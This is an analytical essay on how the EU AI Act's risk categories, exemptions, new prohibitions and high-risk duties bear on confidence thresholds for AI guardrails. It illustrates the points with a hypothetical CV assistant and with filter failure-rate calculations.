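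*When Not to Automate* (2026) scores roles in an organisation to help decide whether to automate them, using a threshold of 0.70 for each of several "gates" and 0.60 for a composite score. The stated reason for 0.70 is that above this point the damage exceeds what measures such as documentation, redundancy and programmes to restore trust have historically been able to repair. It is questionable whether a single number can mark that point, particularly across gates that measure different things.

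The scheme addresses some of the uncertainty. A sensitivity analysis of four example roles shows how far the deciding threshold could rise before the outcome changed. Institutions can also change each threshold to suit their domain, jurisdiction and risk tolerance, provided they take responsibility for the choice and document it, so the 0.70 threshold is a starting point. It applies to decisions about whole roles, and nothing suggests that it would suit a guardrail checking individual answers.

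The legal category could instead adjust a score without fixing a threshold. Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, object that the Act's broad categories leave no room for finer distinctions. Their scheme sorts AI failures into 29 groups, based on more than 1,200 recorded incidents. It scores each vulnerability by likelihood and impact, then adjusts the result for factors including context, exposure to technical problems, remaining risk and "governance tier". This could help a firm decide which problems to fix first. But because the score includes the legal tier, a high value could partly reflect strict rules rather than danger. The scheme also doesn't measure how often a guardrail misses harmful items.

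### Deriving thresholds from legal duties

In the remaining design, the law sets the duties and the provider has to find and defend the threshold values. The best argument for this design is that the provider knows the system and can set each threshold according to the harm that each kind of error would cause. The EU follows common practice in leaving these values open. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), no major regulatory framework has specified what acceptable risk means in measurable terms.

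Paul and Nandy offer one of the more concrete versions. Where the Act requires "appropriate" robustness, they write, "we do not pretend the Act supplies a number". The provider has to declare one, using the formula

required pass rate = max(floor, claimed rate − tolerance)

The pass rate is the share of adversarial tests that the system withstands, not the score at which a guardrail acts. The claimed rate comes from the provider's technical documentation, and the tolerance is the largest drop the provider considers acceptable. The floor comes from a published benchmark or, once one exists, a harmonised standard. If a provider claims 95%, tolerates a drop of 3 percentage points and uses a floor of 90%, its system must pass at least 92% of the tests. The scheme records all three inputs and their sources so that an assessor can challenge them.

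A weakness of the formula is that a provider can lower its own requirement by claiming less. If the provider in the example claimed only 91%, the required rate would fall to 90%. The floor therefore matters a lot, but many uses may have no good benchmark for setting it. Paul and Nandy accept that their thresholds are currently based on expert judgement.

The researchers tried the scheme on the marketing generator and on an advisory chatbot that they classed as high-risk. The scheme found the same 12 problems as manual audits of the two systems, and for the chatbot it cut the work from 72 hours to 18. This is encouraging, but they tested only two systems, and what counted as a problem depended on their reading of the Act.

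The chatbot also shows why a provider needs to revisit a threshold after deriving it. Its operator rebuilt its document collection three times in six weeks, and the rate of made-up answers to a fixed set of questions rose from 3.2% to 7.1%. The scheme would have required a new risk assessment after the first rebuild, even though the model hadn't changed.

If every provider derives its own thresholds, authorities may find them hard to compare. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) accepts that measures and weights will depend on the context and the designer, but argues that providers should declare and justify their choices in a standardised format. This would make differing thresholds easier to audit, though not as easy as a single uniform one.

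### What this means for each category

A prohibition applies regardless of a guardrail's trust score, so inferring employees' emotions is banned even if every output scores 0.99. But detecting prohibited requests is still probabilistic, and one of the newest prohibitions takes this into account. Article 5(1a), in the amended text published by Osborne Clarke, covers systems that can generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. If a system is not intended for this but could foreseeably and reproducibly do it without significant technical modification, selling it is illegal unless it has reasonable and adequate safeguards to "reliably prevent" such output and to correct misuse.

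The Act doesn't give a rate for "reliably". Suppose an image generator receives 100 requests a day for prohibited images. A filter that catches 99% of them will let through one a day on average. That average could be misleading, because if one wording gets past the filter every time, users can share it and reproduce the prohibited output. A provider would have to test for such wordings as well as measure the overall miss rate.

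Deriving thresholds makes most sense for high-risk systems. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) notes that this is the only category with a direct legal duty of accuracy. For the CV assistant, a provider could use the cost rule to set a different minimum trust score for each kind of answer. If a wrong answer about a hobby is only as bad as withholding a right one, the minimum is 0.5. If a wrong answer about years of experience is 4 times as bad as withholding a right one, the minimum is 0.8. For a licence that the job legally requires, if a wrong answer is 19 times as bad, the minimum is 0.95. All three minimums assume calibrated scores.

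Some hazards need a different kind of test because the score for a single answer would not show them. For example, if the assistant makes more mistakes about foreign qualifications than about domestic ones, the provider can discover this only by comparing error rates across many applicants.

Buscemi and colleagues' framework divides the requirements into 11 groups and matches them with two kinds of evidence: controls, such as documented procedures and a manual override, and tests, such as simulated attacks. Each check applies to the data, the model, the development process or the finished product. Their example, from a project with a Swedish carmaker, is an AI system that detects cyberattacks on a vehicle's internal network. A person verifies detections with low confidence, engineers can tune the thresholds at which the system's rules take effect, and the system falls back on simpler rules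 or human monitoring if confidence drops. The evidence includes calibration curves and detection rates.

The framework makes clear what a provider should document, but it gives no threshold values, even for the car, and doesn't specify how many missed attacks would be too many. The car example is also more useful as a demonstration of the method than as a guide to carmakers' legal obligations. EU law on vehicle approval is listed in Section B of Annex I, and Article 2(2) exempts high-risk systems in products covered by that section from most of the Act's direct requirements.

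For limited-risk systems, whether a threshold could be used depends on the duty. The duty to disclose that a chatbot is an AI system applies regardless of how good its answers are. The exception is when this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed person, and a trust score doesn't measure that.

The duty to mark synthetic content is more closely related to thresholds. Article 50(2) requires marking methods to be "robust and reliable", among other things, within the limits of what is technically possible and affordable. A provider can mark text with a watermark, a statistical pattern in the choice of words. A detector typically scores how strongly the pattern appears, and someone has to set the threshold score for labelling a text as artificial. A higher threshold wrongly labels less human writing but misses more marked text, especially after paraphrasing.

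COMPL-AI included a test for both kinds of error, but in 2024 all 12 models scored 0 because none had a built-in watermark. The Act leaves the details of marking to codes of practice, and the Commission can set common rules if it finds a code inadequate, so this process could eventually produce an official threshold.

Marking also has to be judged separately from safety. Paul and Nandy examined a marketing generator, a limited-risk system, and counted the lack of machine-readable marks on its outputs as a violation of Article 50(2). They also listed the safety filter's 34% miss rate under Article 15. That article applies only to high-risk systems, so it did not oblige the company to improve its filter, although the company had good reason to.

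For minimal-risk systems, thresholds are voluntary. Gasiola and colleagues explain that the legislators treated the risks of these systems as acceptable, and that the Act only encourages providers to adopt codes of conduct (Article 95) and follow the high-risk requirements voluntarily. The provider of a spam filter can therefore choose a threshold of 0.5 or 0.99, and an industry code could recommend a default that the law doesn't require.

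A fixed number for each category would also make mistakes about the two lower categories more serious. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) tested an AI system that sorted descriptions of other systems into the four categories. It had an F1 score of 0.87 for prohibited systems and 0.85 for high-risk ones, but 0.65 for limited-risk ones. About half of the systems it labelled limited-risk belonged in other categories. Some of these errors may come from the benchmark, which, unlike Article 50, defines limited risk partly by closeness to critical domains.

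### A chatbot in two categories

Suppose the CV assistant becomes a recruitment chatbot that answers applicants' questions, writes messages to them and ranks their applications. The main duties under the categories that apply to it differ in kind and start at different times, so its provider can't simply pick the strictest category's threshold.

| Duty | Applies from | Does a score matter? |
|---|---|---|
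| Support staff's AI literacy (Article 4) | February 2025 | No |
| Tell applicants that they are talking to AI (Article 50(1)) | August 2026 | No |
| Mark generated text (Article 50(2)) | August 2026, or December 2026 for systems already on the market | Yes, for detecting the mark |
| Meet the high-risk requirements (Annex III, point 4) | December 2027 | Yes, for each relevant hazard |

Raising the chatbot's minimum trust score from 0.8 to 0.95 might help with the high-risk requirements, but it would not correct an applicant's belief that the messages come from a person. Buscemi and colleagues treat the transparency duties as largely contained in the high-risk requirements. This may be convenient for a checklist, but a provider that waited for the high-risk requirements to apply before telling applicants about the AI would miss the transparency deadline by 16 months.

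## Can a guardrail change the category of a system?

A guardrail usually doesn't change a system's category, which depends mostly on what the provider intends the system for. Adding an excellent guardrail to a hiring tool, for example, doesn't change the tool's purpose. Article 6(3) exempts some systems that perform only minor tasks in sensitive areas, and a guardrail may help a provider show that its system qualifies. The clear exception is a pair of prohibitions, in effect since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate intimate material of people without their consent or child sexual abuse material. Many of these systems are legal to sell only if their safeguards are good enough.

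### Why a well-guarded hiring tool stays high-risk

Suppose the provider of the CV assistant raises the minimum trust score from 0.8 to 0.95 and shows that wrong answers have fallen by 90%. The assistant is still meant for analysing job applications, so point 4 of Annex III still covers it. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) take the same approach to human involvement. The "only relevant determinant" under Annex III is whether the intended purpose includes a listed use. Requiring a recruiter to check every answer therefore does not by itself take the assistant out of the high-risk category, and it is hard to see why an automatic check would.

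The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have safeguards. If good safeguards took a system out of the high-risk category, the rules on testing those safeguards would no longer apply to it. A provider could claim that its guardrail catches 99% of wrong answers, and the high-risk rules would not require it to prove this. Providers also have to classify a system before they sell it, when the guardrail has no record in real use.

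The drawback is that a careful provider's system ends up in the same category as a careless provider's. The careful provider should at least find the high-risk requirements easier to meet.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk thresholds as limits on the likelihood and severity of harm. It gives the example of the UK nuclear industry, where a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year. A plant with a risk of 1 in 5,000 could get below that limit with a safeguard that made deaths ten times less likely. Koessler and colleagues disagree with researchers who have called the boundaries between the AI Act's categories risk thresholds, because the Act does not define these boundaries by likelihood and severity. A tenfold fall in wrong answers therefore does not bring the CV assistant any closer to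 a lower category.

The European Commission's guidelines are not final. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that the draft was due on 2 February 2026 and published on 19 May. The compliance vendor Secure Privacy and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded report that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. No final version seems to have appeared by early December. The final guidelines will not be binding either, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard still regards the draft as a strong indication of how the Commission will assess systems, and expects national authorities to follow it.

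### The exceptions in Article 6(3)

Article 6(3) allows a provider to treat a system as not high-risk even though Annex III lists its use. It does not help with systems that are high-risk because of the product-safety laws in Annex I. Using the European Commission's draft, a provider could work through the exemption like this:

1. Establish whether the intended purpose falls under Annex III. If it does not, the system needs no exemption.
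2. Check whether the system profiles people. If it does, it is high-risk and the exemption is unavailable.
3. Check whether the system's task meets at least one of the four conditions in the table below.
4. Look at the larger system. A component that meets a condition still counts as high-risk if it works with other components to influence decisions about individuals in a listed use.
5. Document the assessment before selling the system or putting it into service, and register the system in the EU database.

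The examples in the table come from the draft, which takes them from several of the Annex III areas.

| Condition | Could qualify | Would not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Performing a narrow procedural task | Checking an applicant's bar membership against the official register | Ranking files or labelling them "useful" and "less useful" |
| (b) Improving the result of a completed human activity | Flagging contradictions in finished work | Proposing a substantially different decision |
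| (c) Detecting patterns in past human decisions, or departures from them | Auditing past hiring decisions with anonymised data | Inferring criteria from past decisions and proposing a new assessment |
| (d) Preparing for an assessment | Pointing an official to the relevant legal provisions | Recommending how to decide the case |

Under all four conditions, the system must not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The Commission wants authorities to read the conditions narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. For condition (b), it points out that the legislators chose "improve" rather than "review", so the system may refine a person's work but not reverse it.

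Condition (c) allows AI a larger role. A system may compare a human assessment with earlier ones, but only after a person has completed the assessment. The comparison may lead someone to change it, and any later human review must be thorough.

Some guardrails that check people's work could meet these conditions themselves. For example, a tool might flag contradictions between a recruiter's finished notes and the CV. A guardrail that checks another AI system's answers could not rely on condition (b) or (c) in this way, because no person has completed the work it is checking.

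The bar on profiling is probably a bigger obstacle in recruitment. The Act takes its definition of profiling from EU data protection law, which covers automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their reliability or performance at work. Predicting how well people can do a task is profiling, though sorting them by age or height is not necessarily.

A system can lose the exemption by profiling people other than the applicants. In one of the Commission's examples, a tool looks for departures from a company's earlier hiring decisions, which could meet condition (c). But the tool also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conduct the interviews, so it is profiling them and the exemption does not apply. The CV assistant could also lose the exemption for profiling whenever it judges whether an applicant's experience suits a job. A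 more accurate guardrail would not help, because even accurate profiling rules out the exemption.

A provider that claims the exemption has to explain in writing:

- what the system is for
- why Annex III covers it
- which condition it meets, and why
- why it does not profile people

The 2026 amendment removed two items from the information that providers must register, but the European Parliament and Council kept the registration requirement, which they considered crucial for market surveillance and public accountability. National authorities can ask for the written assessment and reclassify the system if they disagree with it. They can also fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the high-risk rules. An employer considering an exempt tool can look it up in the database.

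### Could a guardrail confine a system to a narrow task?

Suppose the provider limits the CV assistant to copying job titles, employers and dates out of a CV, so that it no longer tells a recruiter whether an applicant has enough experience. A guardrail enforces this by scoring each question and blocking requests for a judgement.

In the European Commission's draft examples, software that displays an unaltered employment history may fall outside the high-risk use. A tool that organises the information in CVs into a searchable database falls within it but can qualify for the exemption. (The draft calls this a narrow procedural task but cites condition (d), which covers preparatory tasks, so the final version may need a correction.) Comparing an applicant's experience with the selection criteria, however, is a high-risk use. The recruiter's original question was whether an applicant has the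 five years of payroll experience that the job requires, and answering it means making this comparison.

The reduced assistant therefore has a reasonable case for exemption, but that case depends on its task being narrow. The provider must describe the task consistently in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The guardrail makes this description more credible by showing that the provider has taken steps to keep the assistant within it. If the provider advertised the assistant as a way to find the best five applicants, the same guardrail would be almost useless as evidence.

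The draft gives no figure for how well the guardrail would have to work. Suppose recruiters ask 10,000 questions a month, 500 of which ask for a judgement, and the guardrail blocks 98% of those. Ten judgements a month still get through. The provider could argue that these are mistakes or misuse, which the Act distinguishes from intended purpose. An authority could reply that a tool which regularly gives recruiters opinions about applicants is influencing who gets hired. The provider would be in a stronger position if the software could return only passages copied from the CV, because the restriction would not depend on a threshold.

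A guardrail could even weaken the case for exemption. The Commission gives the example of software that files visa documents, which can be exempt only if it does not evaluate, filter out or hide documents. The Commission also says that a system that scores or ranks its input data is unlikely to be performing a narrow procedural task. Suppose the CV assistant's guardrail withholds any extract with a trust score below 0.8. If extracts about foreign qualifications tend to score lower, recruiters will see less about the people who hold them. It would be safer to show the original CV whenever the guardrail withholds an extract.

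Dividing the product into parts does not change its category either. If one component extracts facts from CVs, another compares them with a job description and a third ranks the applicants, the Commission would assess all three as a single system. It takes the same view of AI agents that carry out linked actions for a high-risk purpose. The extractor could be exempt only if it were genuinely separable and its output did not materially influence individual decisions. Even a perfect guardrail around the extractor would not exempt it while the ranking relied on its output.

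If the argument for exemption succeeds, the high-risk duties, including the duty to test against thresholds defined in advance, no longer apply to the provider or the deployer. The guardrail that helped to justify the exemption would face less legal scrutiny than the same guardrail in a high-risk system. This is a good reason to read the conditions narrowly and to ask for evidence about the guardrail in the written assessment.

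### Is a low probability of harm enough?

The provider might instead keep the full CV assistant and argue that its guardrail makes harmful mistakes extremely rare. Whether that argument could work depends on how the Act combines the probability and severity of harm.

Gasiola and colleagues compare several ways of combining them. The most familiar is expected risk:

expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

The expected risk of a harmful event E is P(E) × s(E), its probability times its severity. Suppose one system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing harm with a severity of 10,000, and another has a 1 in 2 chance of causing harm with a severity of 2. Both have an expected risk of 1, so a regulator who looked only at expected risk would treat a rare disaster the same as a common nuisance.

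In a severity-first approach, the regulator first decides which harms are serious enough to matter, and considers probability only for those. The regulator would rule out a nuisance at the start but still consider a disaster. A regulator who began with probability might dismiss the disaster as too unlikely before considering how bad it would be.

Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act implies that severity should be considered first. Article 5 prohibits police from using live facial recognition in public places, with some exceptions, regardless of how likely harm is in a particular case. Annex III likewise lists uses whose effects on people can be severe. On their reading, probability matters afterwards, when a system found unlikely to interfere with people's rights may leave the high-risk category through Article 6(3).

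A guardrail mostly reduces the probability of harm, not its severity, since losing a job offer is just as bad for the applicant however rarely it happens. If Article 6(3) let providers rely on low probability alone, an excellent guardrail might exempt the CV assistant.

The European Commission's draft provides for "no separate or independent assessment" of whether a system poses a significant risk, apart from the four conditions. A tiny error rate therefore does not exempt a system that meets none of them. A system that meets one can be exempt even if some risk remains.

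The Commission's reading seems better, because Article 6(3) ties the exemption to the conditions. The severity-first account may still explain why the legislators wrote the article as they did. They listed severe uses first, then exempted kinds of task they thought unlikely to affect decisions. But on that account the legislators would already have judged the probability, and a provider could not judge it again with its own figures. Gasiola and colleagues have reason to welcome this, since they warn that providers may choose whichever way of measuring risk suits them.

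### General-purpose assistants that exclude hiring

Many employers could paste CVs into a general-purpose assistant instead of buying a recruitment tool. According to the European Commission's draft, whether the assistant is high-risk depends on how its provider presents it. If the provider describes it as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the assistant's intended purpose includes those uses, particularly when they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what it can do.

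The Commission expects restrictions to be clear, concrete and consistent across all of the provider's material. A restriction in the terms of service does not keep a system out of the high-risk category if other material contradicts it. For example, if a company's terms forbid using its assistant for recruitment but it publishes a guide to shortlisting applicants with the assistant, the system would still be high-risk.

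A guardrail that refuses to rank job applicants would fit such a restriction and make the excluded use less feasible. This is probably the best argument for considering guardrails in classification. But the evidence the Commission lists is all documents, such as instructions, contracts, usage policies and sales material. The Commission doesn't explain how much a technical block would count, or how often it would have to work. A provider would be wise to describe the guardrail in its technical documentation and not to rely on the guardrail alone.

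A court might also decide that this part of the draft stretches the definition of intended purpose too far. Article 3(12) defines intended purpose by what the provider specifies, but the Commission would sometimes infer a high-risk purpose from a provider's failure to exclude it. Since a capable assistant can attempt many of the tasks in Annex III, many assistants could become high-risk by default.

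If an employer turns an assistant that was not high-risk into a recruitment tool, the employer becomes the provider under Article 25 and takes on the provider's duties. The same could happen to an employer that switches off a guardrail against ranking applicants and starts using the assistant to rank them.

The 2026 amendment gives the original provider more reason to state clearly that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. Under the new Article 25(2), the original provider must normally give the new provider documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and technical access for testing. This duty doesn't apply if the original provider has clearly excluded such a change. An employer that ignores the exclusion could therefore become responsible for setting and defending a threshold without any right under this article to learn how the guardrail tends to fail.

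### The prohibitions that depend on safeguards

For most of the prohibited practices, such as inferring employees' emotions, guardrails are irrelevant. The two newest prohibitions work differently.

Article 5(1)(ba) concerns realistic images, videos, audio or similar material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. Article 5(1)(bb) concerns child sexual abuse material, including synthetic material. It has an exception where national law recognises a defence, such as for criminal investigations.

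The European Parliament and Council say they added the prohibitions because these systems have spread since the original Act. They single out "nudification" applications, which can cause lasting psychological harm, particularly to women, and enable abuse on a large scale. They also warn that synthetic child sexual abuse material may normalise and amplify violence against children.

In a review on 22 May 2026, the Commission acknowledged a possible gap in the law but, according to Addleshaw Goddard, put off a fuller evaluation until it had more practical experience. The European Parliament still approved the amendment in June, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, though members were voting on the whole package and not just on these prohibitions.

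If a provider intends its system to generate the prohibited material, selling the system is illegal. Otherwise, selling it is illegal only if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to "reliably prevent" it.

Suppose two companies build image generators for advertising agencies on the same model, and the model can foreseeably and reproducibly produce prohibited images. Company A adds no safeguards. Company B filters requests and outputs, monitors for abuse and acts on reports. A's product is prohibited, but B's may be lawful and would then normally be subject only to the transparency duties for image generators. Both products have the same intended purpose, so the safeguards alone can move B's from the top of the Commission's pyramid to a lower level, which no guardrail can do for the CV assistant.

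The legislators probably had little choice. A test based only on intended purpose would have missed general image generators, because their providers don't intend the prohibited use. Banning the capability would have been too broad, and recital 12 explains that the prohibition should not stop providers from developing the technical ability to generate images.

Recital 12 lists runtime prompt guardrails and content filters among the possible safeguards. It says that, to be adequate, they should match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such output or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. This standard is softer than "reliably prevent" in the article. The article takes precedence, but the recital suggests that the legislators did not expect filters to be perfect.

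What is reasonable also depends on the system. A provider that runs its generator through a website keeps control of it and can follow up reports of misuse, but one that has released its model for anyone to download can do less. The recital mentions open-source release as a factor to consider. Providers also have to correct misuse, so a filter that was adequate at release may not be enough later.

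### What providers and deployers must do

The prohibition on selling such systems applies to providers. A deployer breaks the law only if it uses a system for the purpose of generating prohibited material.

| Situation | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| The provider intends the system for prohibited material | Prohibited from selling it | Prohibited from using it for that purpose |
| A general system with inadequate safeguards, used for ordinary advertising | Prohibited from selling it if such output is foreseeable and reproducible | Allowed to use it |
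| The same system produces a prohibited image by accident | As above, and the accident may be evidence | Not in breach of this prohibition |
| A deployer deliberately makes prohibited material with a well-guarded system | Not in breach if the safeguards are adequate, but must correct misuse that comes to light | Prohibited |

An advertising agency therefore does not have to measure its image generator's failure rate to comply with Article 5. If it found that the filter was failing, it would have good reason to tell the provider, but this prohibition would not stop it from using the generator for product pictures. With the CV assistant, by contrast, both the software company and the employer have duties under the high-risk rules.

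People acting privately do not count as deployers, so someone who privately makes such an image of a classmate seems to fall outside the prohibition on use. The European Parliament and Council note that the same conduct may be a crime under other laws. To prevent private misuse, the Act relies mainly on stopping providers from selling unsafe systems.

### Why no failure rate follows

It is tempting to turn "reliably prevent" into a number, such as one failure in 1,000 attempts. Suppose that a filter fails at this rate and that each attempt is independent of the others. The probability that it fails at least once in n attempts is

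1 − (1 − q)^n

where q is the failure rate. For 1,000 attempts this is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. The same filter would let through an average of 1,000 prohibited outputs per million attempts.

| Failure rate | Chance of at least one failure in 1,000 attempts | Average failures per million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | more than 99.99% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 100 |
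| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 10 |

The filter with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 stops 99.9% of attempts, yet on a popular service it could produce a great many victims. Whether it seems reliable depends on which of these figures one looks at. Gasiola and colleagues found the same ambiguity about which event to count in the Act's definition of risk. Article 5 doesn't specify whether "reliably" refers to a single attempt, a user, or everything the service generates.

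The word "reproducible" causes a similar difficulty. If failures are independent, nobody can get the prohibited output on demand, but enough attempts will almost certainly produce it. A filter that always fails on the same few requests could have the same average failure rate, but its failures would be far more reproducible.

The comparison with the state of the art does not produce a fixed number either, because the same filter could be adequate one year and inadequate the next. In a hypothetical example, a filter that fails once in 1,000 attempts looks very good if the best comparable filters fail once in 500, but inadequate if they fail once in 10,000.

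The text does not support requiring zero failures, though that would be simpler. The European Parliament and Council defend the prohibitions as a proportionate limit on freedom of expression and the freedom to run a business, partly because providers that do not intend to generate the material need only "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The cost rule can give an acceptable failure rate only after someone decides how many lawful images it is worth blocking to stop one prohibited image.

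A filter's score may also measure the wrong thing. The prohibition on intimate material depends on whether the image is realistic, whether the person is identifiable and whether they consented. A filter that scores nudity cannot detect consent, and may give a medical image the same score as an abusive one. The prohibition does not stop a provider from blocking all nudity to be safe. Under recital 12, services that generate intimate images of real people with their consent should have measures to reliably collect and demonstrate that consent. A threshold on image content cannot replace those measures.

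Measuring a filter's failure rate can be legally difficult. To find out how often the filter lets child sexual abuse material through, a provider may have to try to generate it. Recital 13 allows for tests and evaluations of whether a system complies with the prohibition, but only where a defence under national law applies. A provider may therefore need legal advice in each country where it tests before it can estimate the rate.

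## What do the high-risk duties say about thresholds?

The high-risk duties require a provider to choose thresholds, test its system against them and record the results, but they leave every value to the provider. Most providers of systems listed in Annex III also assess their own compliance, so nobody outside the company has to approve a threshold before the system goes on sale. European standards are supposed to supply the detail, but most are unfinished. The draft on risk management describes how to set limits but does not specify any.

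The table lists the duties roughly in the order in which a provider meets them. For Annex III systems they apply from December 2027.

| Duty | What it requires | What it means for thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9(5)) | Acceptable residual risk for each hazard and overall | The provider has to decide what is acceptable |
| Data (Article 10) | Relevant and sufficiently representative data | Covers the data used to set and test a threshold |
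| Testing (Article 9(8)) | Tests against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance | Thresholds are compulsory, but the values are open |
| Logs (Article 12) | Automatic records of events relevant to risk and monitoring | For most systems, no fixed list of what to record |
| Instructions for use (Article 13) | Expected accuracy, known risks and planned changes | The deployer should learn how a threshold affects errors |
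| Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | "Appropriate" levels, with accuracy declared in the instructions | No minimum level |
| Quality management (Article 17) | Written procedures for tests, modifications and responsibilities | Someone has to answer for each threshold |
| Conformity assessment (Article 43) | A check of compliance before sale | Usually done by the provider itself |
| Use (Article 26) | The deployer follows the instructions and monitors the system | Restricts changes by the deployer |
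| Monitoring and incidents (Articles 72 and 73) | The provider collects data on performance and reports serious incidents | Can show that a threshold no longer works |

### Two thresholds in one test

Under Article 9(5), the provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as technically feasible. It must then add controls for the risks it cannot eliminate, and finally give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. A guardrail mostly belongs with the controls, because it catches errors the system still makes. The company behind the CV assistant should therefore ask whether a better design would produce fewer unsupported answers before it chooses between thresholds of 0.8 and 0.9. For example, it could make the assistant quote the CV passage each answer relies on.

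The "probabilistic thresholds" in Article 9(8) are most naturally read as pass marks for the system, used to judge whether the assistant as a whole performs well enough to sell. An operating threshold of 0.8 is instead applied to each answer to determine whether it reaches the recruiter.

Suppose the software company decides before testing that the guardrail may miss at most 5% of unsupported answers, and that the test must show this with 95% confidence. It then runs the guardrail on 1,000 unsupported answers. A guardrail that misses 5% in the long run would miss about 50 of them, but it could miss fewer by chance. To keep the chance of passing such a guardrail below 5%, the company can accept at most 38 misses. If the guardrail misses 30 answers at an operating threshold of 0.8, the assistant passes.

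The company has to fix the metric and the pass mark before testing, so it can't see 74 misses and then set the limit at 8%. But Article 9(8) doesn't prevent it from choosing 20% at the start. The pass mark must be "appropriate to the intended purpose", so the company would have to explain why recruiters can safely receive one in five of the assistant's unsupported answers. Article 8 also requires providers to take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art, which would make a 20% limit hard to defend if comparable products achieved 3%.

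### The data behind the threshold

In the amended text of the Act published by Osborne Clarke, validation data includes data used for tuning a system's "non-learnable parameters". An operating threshold is normally such a parameter, because a person sets it and the model does not learn it. The examples that the software company uses to choose its 0.8 threshold would then count as validation data and have to meet the quality criteria in Article 10.

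The Act defines testing data separately and requires it to provide an independent evaluation. A company that chose a threshold of 0.8 because it worked best on a set of 1,000 answers should therefore not present its result on those same answers as its test.

Article 10 requires data sets to be sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system will be used. They must also reflect the geographical, contextual and behavioural setting, as far as the intended purpose requires. These requirements address a problem Tehabsim and colleagues found with jailbreak detectors, whose thresholds often raised more false alarms on real users' prompts than on curated ones. A provider that set its threshold on tidy, invented CVs would have trouble calling them representative of the CVs applicants send in. Article 10 may well do more to improve thresholds than the article that mentions them. If a system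 does not involve training a model on data, these criteria apply only to its testing data.

Providers must also look for biases that could lead to discrimination. Checking whether the guardrail withholds more answers about applicants of one ethnic origin requires data on their ethnic origin, which data protection law treats as especially sensitive. Article 4a allows providers to process such data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards. The 2026 amendment extended this permission to deployers of high-risk systems, because their actions can cause bias too. An employer that changes the assistant's threshold could therefore check the effect on different groups itself.

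### What a declared accuracy can hide

Article 15 requires the provider to declare the assistant's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The accuracy of the answers that reach recruiters depends on how many the guardrail holds back. Suppose recruiters ask 10,000 questions a month, and the CVs support 9,000 of the assistant's draft answers. The figures below are invented.

| | No guardrail | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.6 |
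|---|---|---|---|
| Supported answers withheld | 0 | 1,800 (20%) | 630 (7%) |
| Unsupported answers let through | 1,000 (100%) | 30 (3%) | 120 (12%) |
| Share of all answers withheld | 0% | 27.7% | 15.1% |
| Accuracy of the answers let through | 90% | 99.6% | 98.6% |

The provider could truthfully declare an accuracy of 99.6% at a threshold of 0.8, even though recruiters would get no answer to more than a quarter of their questions. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 reduces accuracy by only one percentage point but lets through four times as many unsupported answers. A useful declaration would therefore state the threshold and both error rates, although Article 15 does not explicitly say so.

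Article 13 helps somewhat by requiring the instructions to describe any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect the expected accuracy. A threshold that the employer can adjust is surely one such circumstance. Where appropriate, the instructions must also report performance for specific groups. They must list any changes to the system that the provider has planned in advance, which matters when a deployer wants to change the threshold.

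The Act requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, and to resist attempts by outsiders to manipulate them. An applicant might hide text in a CV to make a false claim look well supported and so raise the trust score. A test on honest CVs would not show how often this works. Article 15 requires measures against such inputs where appropriate, but does not specify what share of attacks a system must withstand. It also requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, which would make results easier to compare but would not set the level a system must reach.

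### What the logs need to contain

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and that support monitoring. It lists minimum log contents, such as the time of each use, only for remote biometric identification systems. Providers of other high-risk systems work out for themselves what to record.

A useful guardrail log would contain the score, the threshold in force, the guardrail's version and what happened to the answer. Without the threshold, nobody could tell whether an answer with a score of 0.7 got through because of a fault or because someone had changed the setting. The log would also need to include withheld answers, because without them nobody could count how many good answers the guardrail stopped.

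Under Article 19, providers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law sets a different period. If an applicant complained after eight months, a provider that kept logs for only six might be unable to reconstruct the decision.

### Who checks the provider's choices?

Under Article 43(2), providers of systems in points 2 to 8 of Annex III use a procedure called internal control. The provider checks its own quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the requirements and confirms that it developed the system as documented. The procedure doesn't involve a notified body, which is an outside organisation authorised to assess conformity. The maker of the CV assistant can therefore choose the pass mark, run the test and decide whether the assistant has passed.

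Biometric systems, in point 1, are the main exception. Their providers can use internal control only if they have applied harmonised standards or, where available, common specifications from the Commission. As long as the relevant standards do not exist, providers need a notified body.

For everyone else, outside scrutiny comes later, if at all. Providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market, and authorities can ask for it and for the logs. The quality management system required by Article 17 must include written procedures for testing, including how often to test, and for managing modifications. It must also state who is responsible for what. An inspector could use these records to find out who lowered a threshold and what tests that person had seen. But under self-assessment, a badly chosen threshold could be in use for years before an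 inspector looks at it.

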